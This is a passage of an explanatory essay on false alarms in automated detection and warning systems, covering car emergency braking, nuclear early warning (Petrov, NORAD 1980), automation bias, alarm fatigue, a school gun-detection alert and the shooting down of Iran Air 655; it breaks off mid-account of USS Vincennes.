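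Honda told the regulator that some customers might not have understood the limits of its system. Many owners told NHTSA that dealers could not reproduce the braking or had called it normal. In a *Product Update* notice to dealers dated 24 July 2026, Blank (2026) attributed unexpected deceleration to "software programming issues". A week later, American Honda's *Product Update* (2026) described the new software as a way "to enhance driver experience" by changing when and how hard the cars slow down. Either way, Honda was changing the behaviour that owners had complained about. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* covers similar complaints about the Insight and Passport.

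### What the American rule tests

*Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* (eCFR), a 2024 US rule, will require automatic emergency braking on all new cars and other light vehicles, and it includes two tests for false braking. In one, the car drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate of the kind that covers holes in roadworks. The plate is 2.4 metres wide and 25 millimetres thick, and it reflects radar strongly, although a car can pass over it safely. In the other, the car drives at the same speed between two stationary vehicles 4.5 metres apart. The system fails if it adds 0.25 g or more of deceleration to any braking by the driver, which is enough to slow a car by almost 9 km/h in one second.

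The tests cover two familiar causes of false braking, but only in good conditions. They take place in daylight on a dry, smooth track, away from bridges and overhead signs, and never towards a low sun. The braking system has to work at speeds up to 145 km/h. A car could therefore pass both tests and still brake for a shadow or a bridge on a motorway. Two tests are also too few to measure a rare error. A system that braked falsely at one steel plate in 100 would pass a single run 99 percent of the time.

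The rule applies to vehicles built from September 2029, but the regulator may soon change it. Sidley, a law firm, reported a plan to give manufacturers two more years. By March 2026 the Department of Transportation was drafting an amendment, according to Nelson Mullins' *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*.

### The crashes that automatic braking prevents

In 2017, Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared police-reported crashes among American cars with and without automatic braking, and found that those with a warning and automatic braking ran into the vehicle ahead about 50 percent less often. A larger study in 2025 by a partnership of carmakers and the government found a reduction of 46 percent for 2015–2017 models and 52 percent for 2021–2023 models. When NHTSA issued its rule, it estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000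 injuries a year.

The studies' main figures count crashes in which the equipped car hits the one in front, but not those in which it is hit from behind, which is the kind of crash false braking causes. Even so, automatic braking probably prevents far more crashes than it causes. Suppose that one in 200 cars without it ran into another vehicle each year. If automatic braking halved that rate in a fleet as large as the recalled Hyundais, it would prevent about 1,050 crashes a year. Hyundai knew of four rear-end crashes linked to unwanted braking over 18 months. Even if it had heard of only one in 100 such crashes, the total would have been 400 over the same 18 months.

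This is a strong argument for automatic braking in general but a weak one for any particular setting, because carmakers can reduce false braking and still keep most of the benefit. The right comparison for the recalled Hyundais is between the old tuning and the new, which requires knowing how many real emergencies each would miss. Hyundai's recall report doesn't give those numbers.

### Limits on automatic action

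Delaying the action is the simplest protection, since many false signals disappear within a fraction of a second, but the delay can make the action come too late. A car at 80 km/h that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs about 31 metres to stop, so it can just avoid an obstacle 31 metres away if it brakes immediately. If the software spends another half-second checking the detection, the car travels 11 metres farther before braking and hits the obstacle at 48 km/h.

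A limited first response can recover part of that loss. If the car brakes gently during the half-second, at about 0.25 g, it hits the obstacle at 39 km/h instead. If the detection turns out to be false, the car has lost only 4.5 km/h. Slowing the trains on other Metrolink lines during the Julian earthquake was a similarly limited response. This approach works less well for weapons, because a missile launch cannot be partial.

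An easy override protects people who have time to use it, as the Tesla drivers did with the accelerator. Letting drivers switch the system off permanently is riskier, because someone annoyed by one false activation might then go without protection for years. The American braking rule largely forbids this, with exceptions such as police vehicles, and normally requires the system to return to its default setting each time the car starts. The rule also requires a warning light if the system detects a malfunction or a blocked sensor.

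Designers must also decide what the machine should do when its sensors disagree. A train can usually stop, but stopping is less safe for a car on a motorway and impossible for an aircraft in flight. The revised MCAS switches itself off, which is reasonable for a function that pilots seldom need. Switching off can be dangerous if people depend on the function.

On 1 June 2009 ice blocked the tubes that measured airspeed on Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. When the computers detected that the readings disagreed, they disconnected the autopilot and withdrew the automatic protection against a stall, rather than act on false data as the Qantas computers had done eight months earlier. The aircraft was still flying normally, and correct airspeed readings returned within about a minute. By then the startled crew had pulled the nose up and stalled the aircraft.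 It fell into the Atlantic less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

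## What people add when they check alarms, and how they fail

When an automated system only informs or recommends, a person can check the alarm before anyone acts on it. That person is a second detector, with their own hit rate and false-alarm rate. The check is most useful when the person has evidence that the machine did not use, and least useful when both rely on the same evidence. The best-known check took place in September 1983, in the Soviet bunker that received a false satellite warning of an American attack.

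### Petrov's decision, 1983

Stanislav Petrov's job was to judge whether satellite warnings were valid and report to the main early-warning command centre. That night he decided that all five reported launches were false alarms. The satellite had probably detected sunlight reflected from clouds. The account of his reasons comes from interviews he gave years later.

He thought a real attack would be massive. According to Forden and colleagues, he reasoned that the United States would not start a war with only five missiles. Physics Today reports that he later called this his main reason.

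Petrov also did not completely trust the satellite system, which was fairly new, according to WGBH (2017), a public broadcaster in Boston. Chatham House, a research institute in London, reports in a case study that he had an engineering background and had spent several weeks debugging the main computer. The console gave the warning its highest reliability rating, which made him more suspicious because the system should not have been able to reach that rating in the conditions that night.

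Petrov's other reason was that ground radar could not confirm a launch, as he told the Associated Press in the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015). But the radars could detect missiles only about 15 minutes before impact, roughly halfway through their flight, and Petrov told the journalist David Hoffman that he made his decision less than five minutes after the alarm began. At that point the radars would have shown nothing even if an attack had been on its way. The lack of radar detections became good evidence only later, when any missiles should have been in view.

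Petrov put the odds of a real attack at 50/50, but calling the alarm false was still the better choice because a mistake in that direction would have done less harm. If the attack was real, radars would still have detected it some ten minutes later. Wrongly confirming a false alarm would have encouraged leaders who already feared a surprise attack to prepare for nuclear war.

It is unclear how much depended on Petrov, because the alarm may already have gone up the chain of command, in which case he could correct it but not stop it. Forden and colleagues think the warnings may have gone to the General Staff automatically, since Petrov's account suggests that its officers were calling him for more information. Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (2000) cites Hoffman's interview for the stronger claim that an alert had already gone there automatically. *Soviet and Russian false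 alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) leaves the question open. The system graded alarms as a single target, a group of targets or a massive launch. Some grades, such as a massive launch, may have gone straight to the top, while others may have needed confirmation from lower command centres first. Podvig also warns that there is almost no documentary evidence about Soviet accidents.

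A wrong report from Petrov would probably not have led directly to a launch either. Podvig explains that Soviet leaders could respond to a validated alarm with a "preliminary command", which made it physically possible to transmit a launch order. The General Staff would then normally have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian general, told the Associated Press that the leaders would have waited for confirmation from the radars. The two accounts differ on what confirmation was needed, but in both, Petrov was not the last barrier before nuclear war.

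Other Soviet officers had made a fatal misjudgement less than four weeks earlier. On 1 September 1983 a Korean airliner strayed into Soviet airspace near Kamchatka, where radar operators had been tracking an American surveillance aircraft. According to Chatham House, the operators lost track of the American aircraft and picked up the airliner. A fighter pilot followed the airliner and reported its flashing lights, but nobody on the ground took this as a reason for doubt. He shot it down on orders, killing all 269 people on board. The officers made this mistake even though they had a human observer close to the aircraft, which is much better confirmation than Petrov had.

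### How American officers rejected the June 1980 data

In June 1980 a faulty chip caused displays at American command posts to show false missile counts. Air Force personnel told Hart and Goldwater that every post had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, because no satellite or radar had detected a missile, the numbers did not follow any logical sequence that a real launch would produce, and different posts were receiving very different figures.

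A NORAD talking paper, *3/6 June False Indications*, lists similar features for all the false displays, including one on 28 May. Large counts such as 200, 2,000 and 2,020 appeared suddenly and at different times in different places. On 28 May, for instance, one post's screen showed 2,020 missiles and another's showed 9,000, while NORAD's own showed none.

A simple program could have made most of the checks that Petrov and the American officers made:

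| Ground for doubt | Could a simple program check it? | When the check would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Too few missiles (1983) | Yes, by counting them | A small attack, or the start of a large one |
| A new, unproven system (1983) | Partly, by giving its alarms less weight | When there is no record of errors to set the weight |
| No radar confirmation (1983) | Yes, by comparing detections | Before missiles could be in view |
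| No sensor detections (1980) | Yes, by comparing the display with direct sensor data | When a sensor is broken |
| No logical pattern (1980) | Partly, with limits on counts and timing | A realistic simulation, as in November 1979 |
| Different figures at different posts (1980) | Yes, by comparing the numbers | When every post receives the same wrong number |

The last check is the easiest, because the posts only have to exchange numbers and flag any difference. It would also have been very effective, because the fault inserted wrong digits at random. After the June alerts, the Strategic Air Command introduced a rule that officers compare NORAD's data with the sensors' own before alerting crews. A computer could make that comparison too.

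Looking for a logical pattern is harder to automate. A programmer can write rules to reject particular absurdities, such as missiles that land before they could have arrived, but has to think of each one in advance. The officers knew roughly what an attack should look like, so they could notice oddities that nobody had listed. That knowledge did not help them in November 1979, because the false data came from a simulation of exactly the attack they expected.

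The June 1980 alert continued even after NORAD had correctly concluded that there was no attack. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs the sequence from declassified documents. On 3 June NORAD gave the all-clear at 2:28 a.m., three minutes after the first false display, and assessed the information as false at 2:40. At 2:49 the Pentagon's duty officer raised the conference to a higher level, which set off preparations to launch airborne command posts. He ended it at 2:57. Hart and Goldwater thought he had called the higher-level conference to close the incident properly. The 2023 paper considers this explanation far too generous and finds no good reason why the incident did not end much earlier.

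The second alert, on 6 June, is harder to defend. Three and a half minutes after the first display, NORAD formally reported that there was no attack, and the conference ended within another minute. The Strategic Air Command kept its own alert going for 13 more minutes, although its officers had learned three days earlier that the system was producing false messages. The display had started their procedure, and NORAD's judgement did not automatically cancel it.

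Defense Secretary Brown nevertheless relied on the officers' judgement when he told President Carter to expect another false alert. The National Security Archive quotes him as saying that "human safeguards" would prevent a crisis. The safeguards worked in June 1980, but the officers had help from satellites and radars, which showed nothing. If a sensor had also been wrong, the officers would have had much less evidence that the display was wrong.

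### Trusting the machine too much

People often accept a machine's answer even when better evidence is in front of them. Psychologists call this automation bias. It leads people to act on false alarms and to overlook events that don't set off an alarm.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested both errors in an experiment published in 1999. Students watched gauges during a simulated flight, some of them with a computer aid that announced important events. The students knew the gauges were always right and the aid could be wrong. When the aid failed to announce an event, students with the aid noticed it 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without the aid. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges showed to be wrong, about 65 percent of responses followed the aid.

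Students have little training and nothing at stake, so Mosier and her colleagues also tested airline pilots in a simulator. A message falsely reported an engine fire while the other engine readings stayed normal. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down. Many later remembered seeing other signs of a fire that had not been there. Such false memories are a particular problem for accident investigators and designers, because the person sincerely reports having checked.

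Experience reduces the bias without removing it. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had made some of the suggestions wrong on purpose:

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
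| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The radiologists could see the whole mammogram, so they had the evidence to reject a wrong suggestion, but they saw the suggestion before forming their own opinion. A clinic could have radiologists record a grade before they see the machine's answer. This would take more time, but it would make the two judgements more independent.

These experiments measure what happens when the machine is wrong, but a machine that is usually right can still improve the overall result. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, radiologists who used AI to support breast screening found 29 percent more cancers than those who worked in the usual way. They called back almost the same share of healthy women, 1.5 percent compared with 1.4 percent. Automation bias is therefore a better reason to find out how often and in which cases a machine errs than to stop using it.

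### Ignoring alarms after many false ones

Too many false alarms can make people respond slowly or not at all. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect, after the fable of the boy who cried wolf. Hospital staff speak of alarm fatigue, which covers nuisance alarms as well as false ones.

In 1995 the psychologist James Bliss and two colleagues gave students a demanding computer task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25, 50 or 75 percent were true. About 90 percent of the students matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true, responding to roughly a quarter of them when a quarter were true. The rest tended to respond to all of the alarms or to none.

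Matching feels sensible but is usually a bad strategy for someone who cannot tell true alarms from false ones. Suppose 75 percent of alarms are true. A person who responds to all of them is right 75 percent of the time. A person who responds to a random 75 percent is right in

0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5 percent

of cases. The damage is much greater with rare dangers. A detector with a precision of 1 percent might raise 99 true alarms a year among 10,000 false ones. Someone who matched their response to that precision would respond to one alarm in a hundred, and on average to only one of the 99 real events. The system as a whole would miss almost everything that its detector had caught.

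People outside the laboratory often have other evidence, and then the effect may disappear. In a 2009 study, Christopher Wickens and colleagues examined 495 alerts at five American air traffic control centres. The alerts warned controllers that two aircraft might come too close, and 45 percent were false, ranging from 28 to 58 percent across centres. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no sign that they ignored more of the true ones or reacted to them more slowly. They had often told an aircraft to change course before the alert came. They were watching the same aircraft on radar, so they seldom had only the alert to go on, and they could ignore alerts they had seen were false.

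The public has no radar screen on which to check a tornado warning, and the evidence on how false warnings affect people is mixed. About three quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false. In 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared casualties from American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004, allowing for differences such as the strength of the storm. Where the recent share of false warnings was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12 to 29 percent more people and injured 14 to 32 percent more.

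Surveys suggest that people don't know roughly how often tornado warnings are wrong, though one would expect them to if they learn to ignore warnings. In 2019 JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues published four surveys with 4,162 participants in the south-eastern states. The participants thought tornado warnings were more accurate than they are, and their estimates were unrelated to the actual accuracy of warnings in their own counties. That accuracy also did not predict whether they said they would take shelter. An earlier survey by Joseph Trainor and colleagues had found that people took less protective action in counties where a larger share of warnings were false, but it also found no link between that share and residents' estimates of it.

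The study by Simmons and Sutter deserves more weight than surveys on whether false warnings lead to deaths, because it uses casualty figures rather than what people say about themselves. But it cannot explain the link between false warnings and casualties, because places with many false warnings may differ in other ways that affect casualties, such as housing or how hard their storms are to forecast.

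Hospitals have the most alarms. Over 31 days, Barbara Drew and colleagues recorded more than 2.5 million alarms from 461 patients in five intensive care units in San Francisco. About 187 a day were audible at each bed. The researchers examined 12,671 alarms that signaled irregular heart rhythms and found that 89 percent were false.

Christopher Bonafide and colleagues used video to study how nurses at a children's hospital in Philadelphia responded to alarms. In their first study, published in 2015, 87 percent of the alarms in intensive care and 99 percent on an ordinary ward required no action. Nurses took longer to respond if they had heard many such alarms in the previous two hours. A second study, in 2017, covered 11,745 alarms, and about one in 200 needed a response. Nurses typically took around 10 minutes to respond, but only about one minute when the alarm signalled a potentially fatal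 heart rhythm, which looks more like sensible triage than fatigue.

Triage fails when an urgent alarm resembles the routine ones. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, received reports of 98 alarm-related incidents between January 2009 and June 2012, and 80 of them ended in death. Reporting was voluntary, so the true number is probably higher. Some of the incidents involved alarms that staff had set wrongly or turned off.

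Staff can stay responsive even if they reject most alerts, as long as each one is worth checking. At five hospitals that used a sepsis warning system called TREWS, clinicians evaluated 89 percent of its alerts and confirmed 38 percent of those they evaluated. Roy Adams and colleagues reported in 2022 that patients whose alerts a clinician confirmed within three hours had a death rate nearly 19 percent lower than that of similar patients whose alerts were not confirmed in that time. The study was not randomised, and a busy ward may both answer alerts late and give worse care. But clinicians still evaluated most alerts despite confirming only a minority, which is good evidence that the cry-wolf effect is avoidable.

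### A warning switched off at Guam, 1997

Organisations may also tire of alarms and switch off the system that raises them. On the night of 6 August 1997, Korean Air flight 801 flew into a hill about three nautical miles short of the runway at Guam, killing 228 of the 254 people on board.

The airport's radar had software that compared each aircraft's height with the terrain and warned controllers if an aircraft was dangerously low. The software had produced so many unnecessary warnings that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which ran the system, had blocked it within 54 nautical miles of the radar. Its range was 55 nautical miles, so it worked only in the outermost nautical mile.

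The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the crash, calculated that the software would have warned the controller 64 seconds before impact if the FAA had not blocked the warnings. That would probably have been enough time for the controller to radio the crew and for the crew to climb. The board blamed the captain's poorly executed approach and the other pilots' failure to monitor it, and named the FAA's decision as a contributing cause.

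Blocking the software removed every correct warning along with the false alarms, just as setting its threshold too high for anything to reach would have done. Unnecessary warnings had visibly bothered controllers, but nobody could see the system's benefit until an aircraft came in too low. The FAA could instead have adjusted the warning area around the normal approach paths, though this would have taken more work and left some unnecessary warnings.

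### The hardest cases and the least practice

Designers often keep a person in the system as a safeguard against its errors. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate the tasks they understand well and leave the operator whatever they could not work out how to automate. The operator therefore gets the hardest cases, but has little practice for them because the machine handles everything else.

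Bainbridge also pointed out that designers install an automatic system because it does the job better than a person, then ask a person to check its work. People are bad at watching a display that rarely changes, and their attention declines within about half an hour. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators learn the least from daily work.

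American missile-warning officers held thousands of conferences in 1979 and 1980, which gave them a lot of practice at identifying false alarms. They could practise recognising a real attack only in exercises. The officers had handled erroneous data well, but Senators Hart and Goldwater worried about whether they would have coped with a real attack that began with stray data.

In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. With tools so rare, the volunteers became used to answering "no" and gave up the search sooner, even though the pictures were no harder. Human checkers are therefore likely to do worst at spotting the rare dangers that automated detectors exist to find.

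Airports counter this by inserting artificial images of weapons into the X-ray pictures that screeners see at work. After the screener responds, the computer reveals that the weapon was not real. The inserted images make weapons seem more common, give screeners practice, and measure each screener's hit rate. Doing the same in missile warning would be dangerous, as the simulated attack of November 1979 showed. Missile-warning officers have to practise on separate equipment, where they know that the attack is an exercise.

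### A cancelled gun alert in Baltimore County, 2025

Even a quick and correct human check fails if the result does not reach everyone who received the alarm. On 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was eating crisps outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, when software that scans the school's security cameras for guns raised an alert. Armed police arrived 19 minutes later, long after school staff had cancelled the alert, and handcuffed and searched him.

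The software comes from a company called Omnilert. Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, describes several stages of checking. If the software judges that an object is probably a firearm, Omnilert's monitoring staff look at the image and may forward it to the school district. The district's safety specialists then either validate the alert and call the police or cancel it. Principals and other staff receive the same alerts, but only for awareness, according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), which gives this timeline:

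| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police representative review and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first police officer arrives |

Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated, and The Baltimore Banner reported the findings. The principal had opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video, and paused it to enlarge the image. Anyone doing this on a phone could overlook the separate text message announcing the cancellation. The principal noticed it only after speaking to police who had already cleared the school grounds.

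The investigators also found that the software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, which held an object that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers near his hip. This corrected the popular story that the software had mistaken a crisp packet for a gun. Matthews adds that the object's reflective surface played a part. Omnilert's spokesperson told The Baltimore Banner that the image closely resembled a gun. Allen said the picture an officer showed him looked like a bag of crisps.

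The Inspector General found no racial bias in the software, which does not factor in a person's race or sex. Allen is Black, and his grandfather still believes bias played a part. He also questioned whether the principal would have called the police about white students. Testing the software could not answer that question.

Human checking had removed most of the system's false and nuisance alarms up to that point. Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96 percent of the objects the software flagged. Of the alerts that reached the schools between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1 percent required a call to the police. If both figures hold for the same period, 1,000 flagged objects led to 40 alerts and fewer than one necessary call to the police. Some of the remaining alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look, so not all of them were false.

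These figures also suggest why a rare slip by one recipient was likely eventually. Fifteen people received the Kenwood alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. If each recipient had a 1 in 10,000 chance of mistakenly acting on any cancelled alert, the chance that at least one of the fifteen would do so over 1,000 cancelled alerts would be about 78 percent. With three recipients, it would be about 26 percent.

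The Inspector General recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, train staff twice a year, and have everyone use Omnilert's app instead of text messages. The investigators could not confirm that staff had received the training they were supposed to, because nobody provided attendance logs. They also warned that schools lose control of an alert once the police are involved, according to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*. The district accepted the recommendations and retrained its administrators in November 2025. By then police had responded to another alert at Parkville High School, where they moved students and searched for a weapon but found none, according to WMAR's *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school*.

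On 17 November 2026 Allen and three friends sued Omnilert, the county, its school board and individual officials. No court has yet tested their claims. The students allege that the software put the probability of a gun at 90 percent, that officers handcuffed all four at gunpoint, and that the principal sent the police officer a screenshot without checking whether the alert was still active. *Students sue Baltimore County schools* (Griffith, 2026) quotes their accusation that officials used the technology "with no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts". They also allege that more than 99 percent of the alerts were false, which goes further than the Inspector General's finding. Omnilert has maintained that the system worked as designed, by detecting a possible threat and passing it to people for review.

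Omnilert also faces a lawsuit over the January 2025 shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville, which killed a student. Another student, who was injured, claims that the software was running but failed to detect the gun before the shooting. If that is true, raising the threshold to spare students like Allen could make such misses more common.

The failure at Kenwood had a simpler remedy that would not affect the hit rate. The students' lawyers at the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law recommend that cancellations go automatically into the police dispatch system, and that dispatchers check whether an alert is still active before they send officers. Omnilert could also display "cancelled" across the image at the original link, so that anyone who enlarged the picture would see it.

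## Do these failures show that general intelligence is needed?

In 1995 the Russians needed information about the Norwegian rocket that no sensor could supply. Some writers generalise from such cases and argue that automation cannot screen its own alarms without the broad knowledge that people have. The argument has four premises:

1. A detector's signal stands for the danger only while certain conditions hold.
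2. Nobody can list in advance all the conditions that would break this link.
3. Recognising a condition that is not on the list takes knowledge from outside the detector's task.
4. Narrow automation lacks that knowledge.

Therefore narrow automation cannot reliably screen out its own false alarms in an open world, where new kinds of situation keep turning up.

The conclusion follows if "reliably" means "every time", but not if it means "often enough to be useful", because the premises don't include how often an unlisted condition occurs.

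### Versions of the argument

The computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith worked out the first two premises in detail in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985). He argued that a mathematical proof that the software was correct would not have stopped the radar at Thule from reporting the Moon as missiles. Engineers begin with a simplified model of the world, then write a specification of what the program should do, then write the program itself. A proof of correctness shows only that the program meets the specification.

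Suppose a specification requires two numbers, A and B, whose product is a given number C. A program that always returns 1 and C meets it, even if the specification's author wanted 2 and 7 for 14. At Thule the problem was in an earlier step, the model of the sky, which left out the Moon. Every model leaves something out, because a complete one would be too complicated to use. Smith gives the everyday example of a traffic light that detects waiting cars by their metal. A bicycle contains too little metal, so the light may not change for its rider.

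Thompson, in *There Will Always Be Another Moonrise*, applied this reasoning to launch on warning, the policy of firing one's own missiles before the enemy's arrive. A computer could make that decision reliably only if its designers had described every circumstance that might affect it, which Thompson considered impossible in principle. Thompson's argument also requires that nobody can learn from the mistakes. Programmers can correct a billing program after it makes the embarrassing mistake of demanding £0.00 from a customer, but they would have no chance to correct a launch system after a mistaken launch.

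The other two premises appear often in writing about common sense and weapons. In *Toward a New Science of Common Sense*, Brachman and Levesque (2021) define common sense as the ability to use ordinary experience effectively in pursuit of practical goals. They think people rely on it when something unusual interrupts a routine. In *Machines like Us*, they imagine a driverless car at a traffic light that is stuck on red. The car waits indefinitely, while a human driver would soon work out what had happened. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) makes the same point about weapons that choose their own targets. He writes that an autonomous system in Petrov's position would have done "whatever it was programmed to do".

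These writers recommend different things. Smith wanted treaties that slow weapons down. Thompson wanted human supervision wherever a system depends heavily on context, and no automation where supervision is impossible. Scharre prefers teams of people and machines, with a person able to stop the weapon. He grants in a footnote that artificial general intelligence could in theory adapt to new situations, but warns that it might bring more serious problems. Brachman and Levesque come closest to saying that automation should wait, since they would not deploy any system described as autonomous until it has common sense. They wrote before today's general-purpose AI models existed.

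Smith's version also gives no reason to prefer a general intelligence. He thought people and computers face the same limit, because both reason from partial models. He was as uneasy about a person deciding within seconds whether to destroy Europe as he was about a computer making that decision.

### Faults that need no outside knowledge

The premise about the signal is hard to dispute, but many false alarms have other causes. The missile counts in June 1980 came from a faulty chip, not from any weakness in the link between a hot rocket motor and a missile. Faults inside the system also largely caused Japan's magnitude 9.9 warning and the Nevada alert.

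The software-safety specialist Nancy Leveson, quoted by the blogger egdaylight, holds that virtually all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements. Requirements depend on somebody's model of the world, which seems to favour the argument that general intelligence is needed, but improving them does not always take broad knowledge. NORAD required its line checks to have the same format as an attack warning, and a communications engineer who knew nothing about Soviet strategy could have seen the danger in that. Seeing the danger in Boeing's decision to rely on one sensor did not take broad knowledge either.

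### Causes that nobody listed

The premise that designers cannot foresee the conditions on the list is true of the list as a whole, but seldom of a single condition. The designers at Thule could have foreseen the Moon. Scharre gives a similar example from the F-22 fighter's first Pacific deployment, when eight aircraft crossed the international date line and their computers shut down. Everyone involved knew that the date line existed, but no test had revealed how crossing it would affect the software. Other conditions are impossible to foresee. According to Smith, an early attempt to override the Moon alarm failed because an iceberg had cut an undersea telephone cable.

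An endless list matters less if the missing items are rare, and operators can estimate how rare they are. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a formula that he credited to Alan Turing:

chance that the next case is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / cases seen so far

If operators have traced the causes of 1,000 false alarms and 20 of those causes appeared only once, the next false alarm has about a 2 percent chance of coming from a cause they have never seen. This estimate assumes that conditions stay the same, and it requires a long record. American missile-warning officers could build up such a record in months because they evaluated several detections a day, but a system that raises one false alarm in ten years would never produce one. Thompson's condition about learning from mistakes therefore distinguishes these cases well. Google could let its phone network make mistakes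 and then improve it, but nobody could do that with automatic nuclear retaliation.

Designers can also avoid listing every harmless cause by describing the danger more fully. Google's phone network rejects many causes of shaking that nobody thought of, because the shaking does not spread like an earthquake's waves. Similarly, requiring satellites and radar to agree excludes anything that is not both hot and flying. Harmless things that fit the whole description, like the Norwegian rocket, still get through, but they are far fewer than the things that can fool one sensor.

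People can sometimes reject a false alarm without knowing what caused it. Petrov did not know that sunlight had caused his, and the American officers in June 1980 did not know that a faulty chip had caused theirs. They knew what an attack should look like, and what they saw did not match. This is knowledge about the danger the detector is meant to detect, and engineers can write at least some of it into a rule.

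### The rule that five missiles are too few

Petrov doubted the 1983 alarm mainly because it showed so few missiles. Chatham House accepts that programmers could make a warning system's algorithms take the number of missiles into account, but doubts that they could include every possible outcome. A program that ignored any attack by fewer than ten missiles would have dismissed the 1983 alarm.

It is easy to write a rule that would have prevented the last failure. The complaint is only partly fair in this case, because the Soviet system already graded alarms by size, and Petrov did not need hindsight to think that five was too few. But a better test of the rule is to apply it to alarms that did not inspire it:

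| Alarm | Missiles reported | Would the rule reject it? |
|---|---|---|
| The Moon over Greenland, 1960 | Many | No |
| Falling object off Oregon, October 1979 | 1 | Yes |
| Simulated attack at NORAD, November 1979 | A full-scale attack | No |
| Soviet training launch, March 1980 | 4 | Yes |
| Faulty chip, June 1980 | 2, soon rising to 200 | Only for the first seconds |
| Sunlight over Montana, 1983 | 5 | Yes |
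| Norwegian research rocket, 1995 | 1 | Yes |

The rule would have rejected four of the seven alarms, but not the two that sent American bomber crews to their aircraft.

A more serious objection is that the rule would also dismiss a real attack by a few missiles. Hart and Goldwater record that the training launch of March 1980 involved four real missiles, and that one of them produced the unusual forecast that worried the officers. The officers were right to look into it. In 1995 the Russians had reason to fear a single warhead that could blind their radars, and a program that ignored small numbers of missiles would have ignored such an attack.

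But this objection also applies to Petrov, who reasoned the same way. His decision was defensible because the radars could still have corrected it. A program could likewise hold a small alarm until the radars had time to confirm it, instead of discarding it.

### Three observers in Petrov's seat

Imagine three observers taking turns in Petrov's seat, with no telephone and no information except what is on the screen. One is a program that reports every detection above a threshold. Another is the same program with the rule about ten missiles. The last is a general intelligence, either a person or a machine, that knows a great deal about politics, satellites and war. They face three different nights:

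| Observer | Sunlight that looks like five missiles | Real attack by five missiles | Simulated attack by hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold program | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Program with the rule | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| General intelligence that reasons like Petrov | Right | Wrong | Probably wrong |

If the screen is identical on the first two nights, any observer who sees only the screen must treat them alike. Broad knowledge can help the observer choose the better answer, but not determine which night it is.

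The probability that the alarm was real can be calculated with Bayes' rule, but this requires figures that were not on Petrov's screen. Suppose the odds of an attack on any one night are 1 to 100,000, and that 1 percent of attacks would begin with five missiles. If the satellites produce a false alarm of this kind once in 1,000 nights, the odds that the attack is real are only 1 to 10,000. To reach the 50/50 that Petrov reported, such false alarms would have to happen only once in 10 million nights, or about 27,000 years. The satellites had been on duty for roughly a year, so nobody could have known that false alarms were that rare. A technician with a good record of the system's errors could make a better decision than a far more intelligent observer without one.

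A general intelligence gains a real advantage when it has a telephone, because it can work out what else to check. According to Chatham House, Petrov looked for visual confirmation, but the weather was too bad. In an interview with the research organisation 80,000 Hours, Scharre suggested having an AI system work out what to check, by asking it to make the case that an alarm is false. It might suggest checking for test data in the computers or a research rocket in the air, and the officers would still make the decision.

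Scharre would not ask the system for the probability of an attack, because nobody has data on surprise nuclear attacks to test the answer against. He recalls VRYAN, a Soviet computer system of the 1980s that was supposed to predict an American attack from signs such as growing stocks in blood banks. Intelligence officers had an incentive to file reports, so they gave it worthless data. The lack of test data is a good reason for caution about machines, but people have never practised on a real surprise attack either.

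### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system, a network of radar and computers, had tracked the airliner correctly, but the crew misinterpreted the track and raised a false alarm.

The airliner was flying slowly and climbing in a civilian air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*. The crew of the USS Vincennes concluded that it was descending towards the ship at a fighter's speed. Captain Will Rogers ordered two missiles launched, which hit the airliner 9 miles away. According to Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*, the ship's data tapes show that the airliner kept to a steady course and continuously sent a civilian identification code. Crew members reported a military code associated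 with Iran's F-14 fighters, but the tapes don't show one. Another American warship, USS Sides, judged the aircraft non-hostile only seconds before the Vincennes fired.

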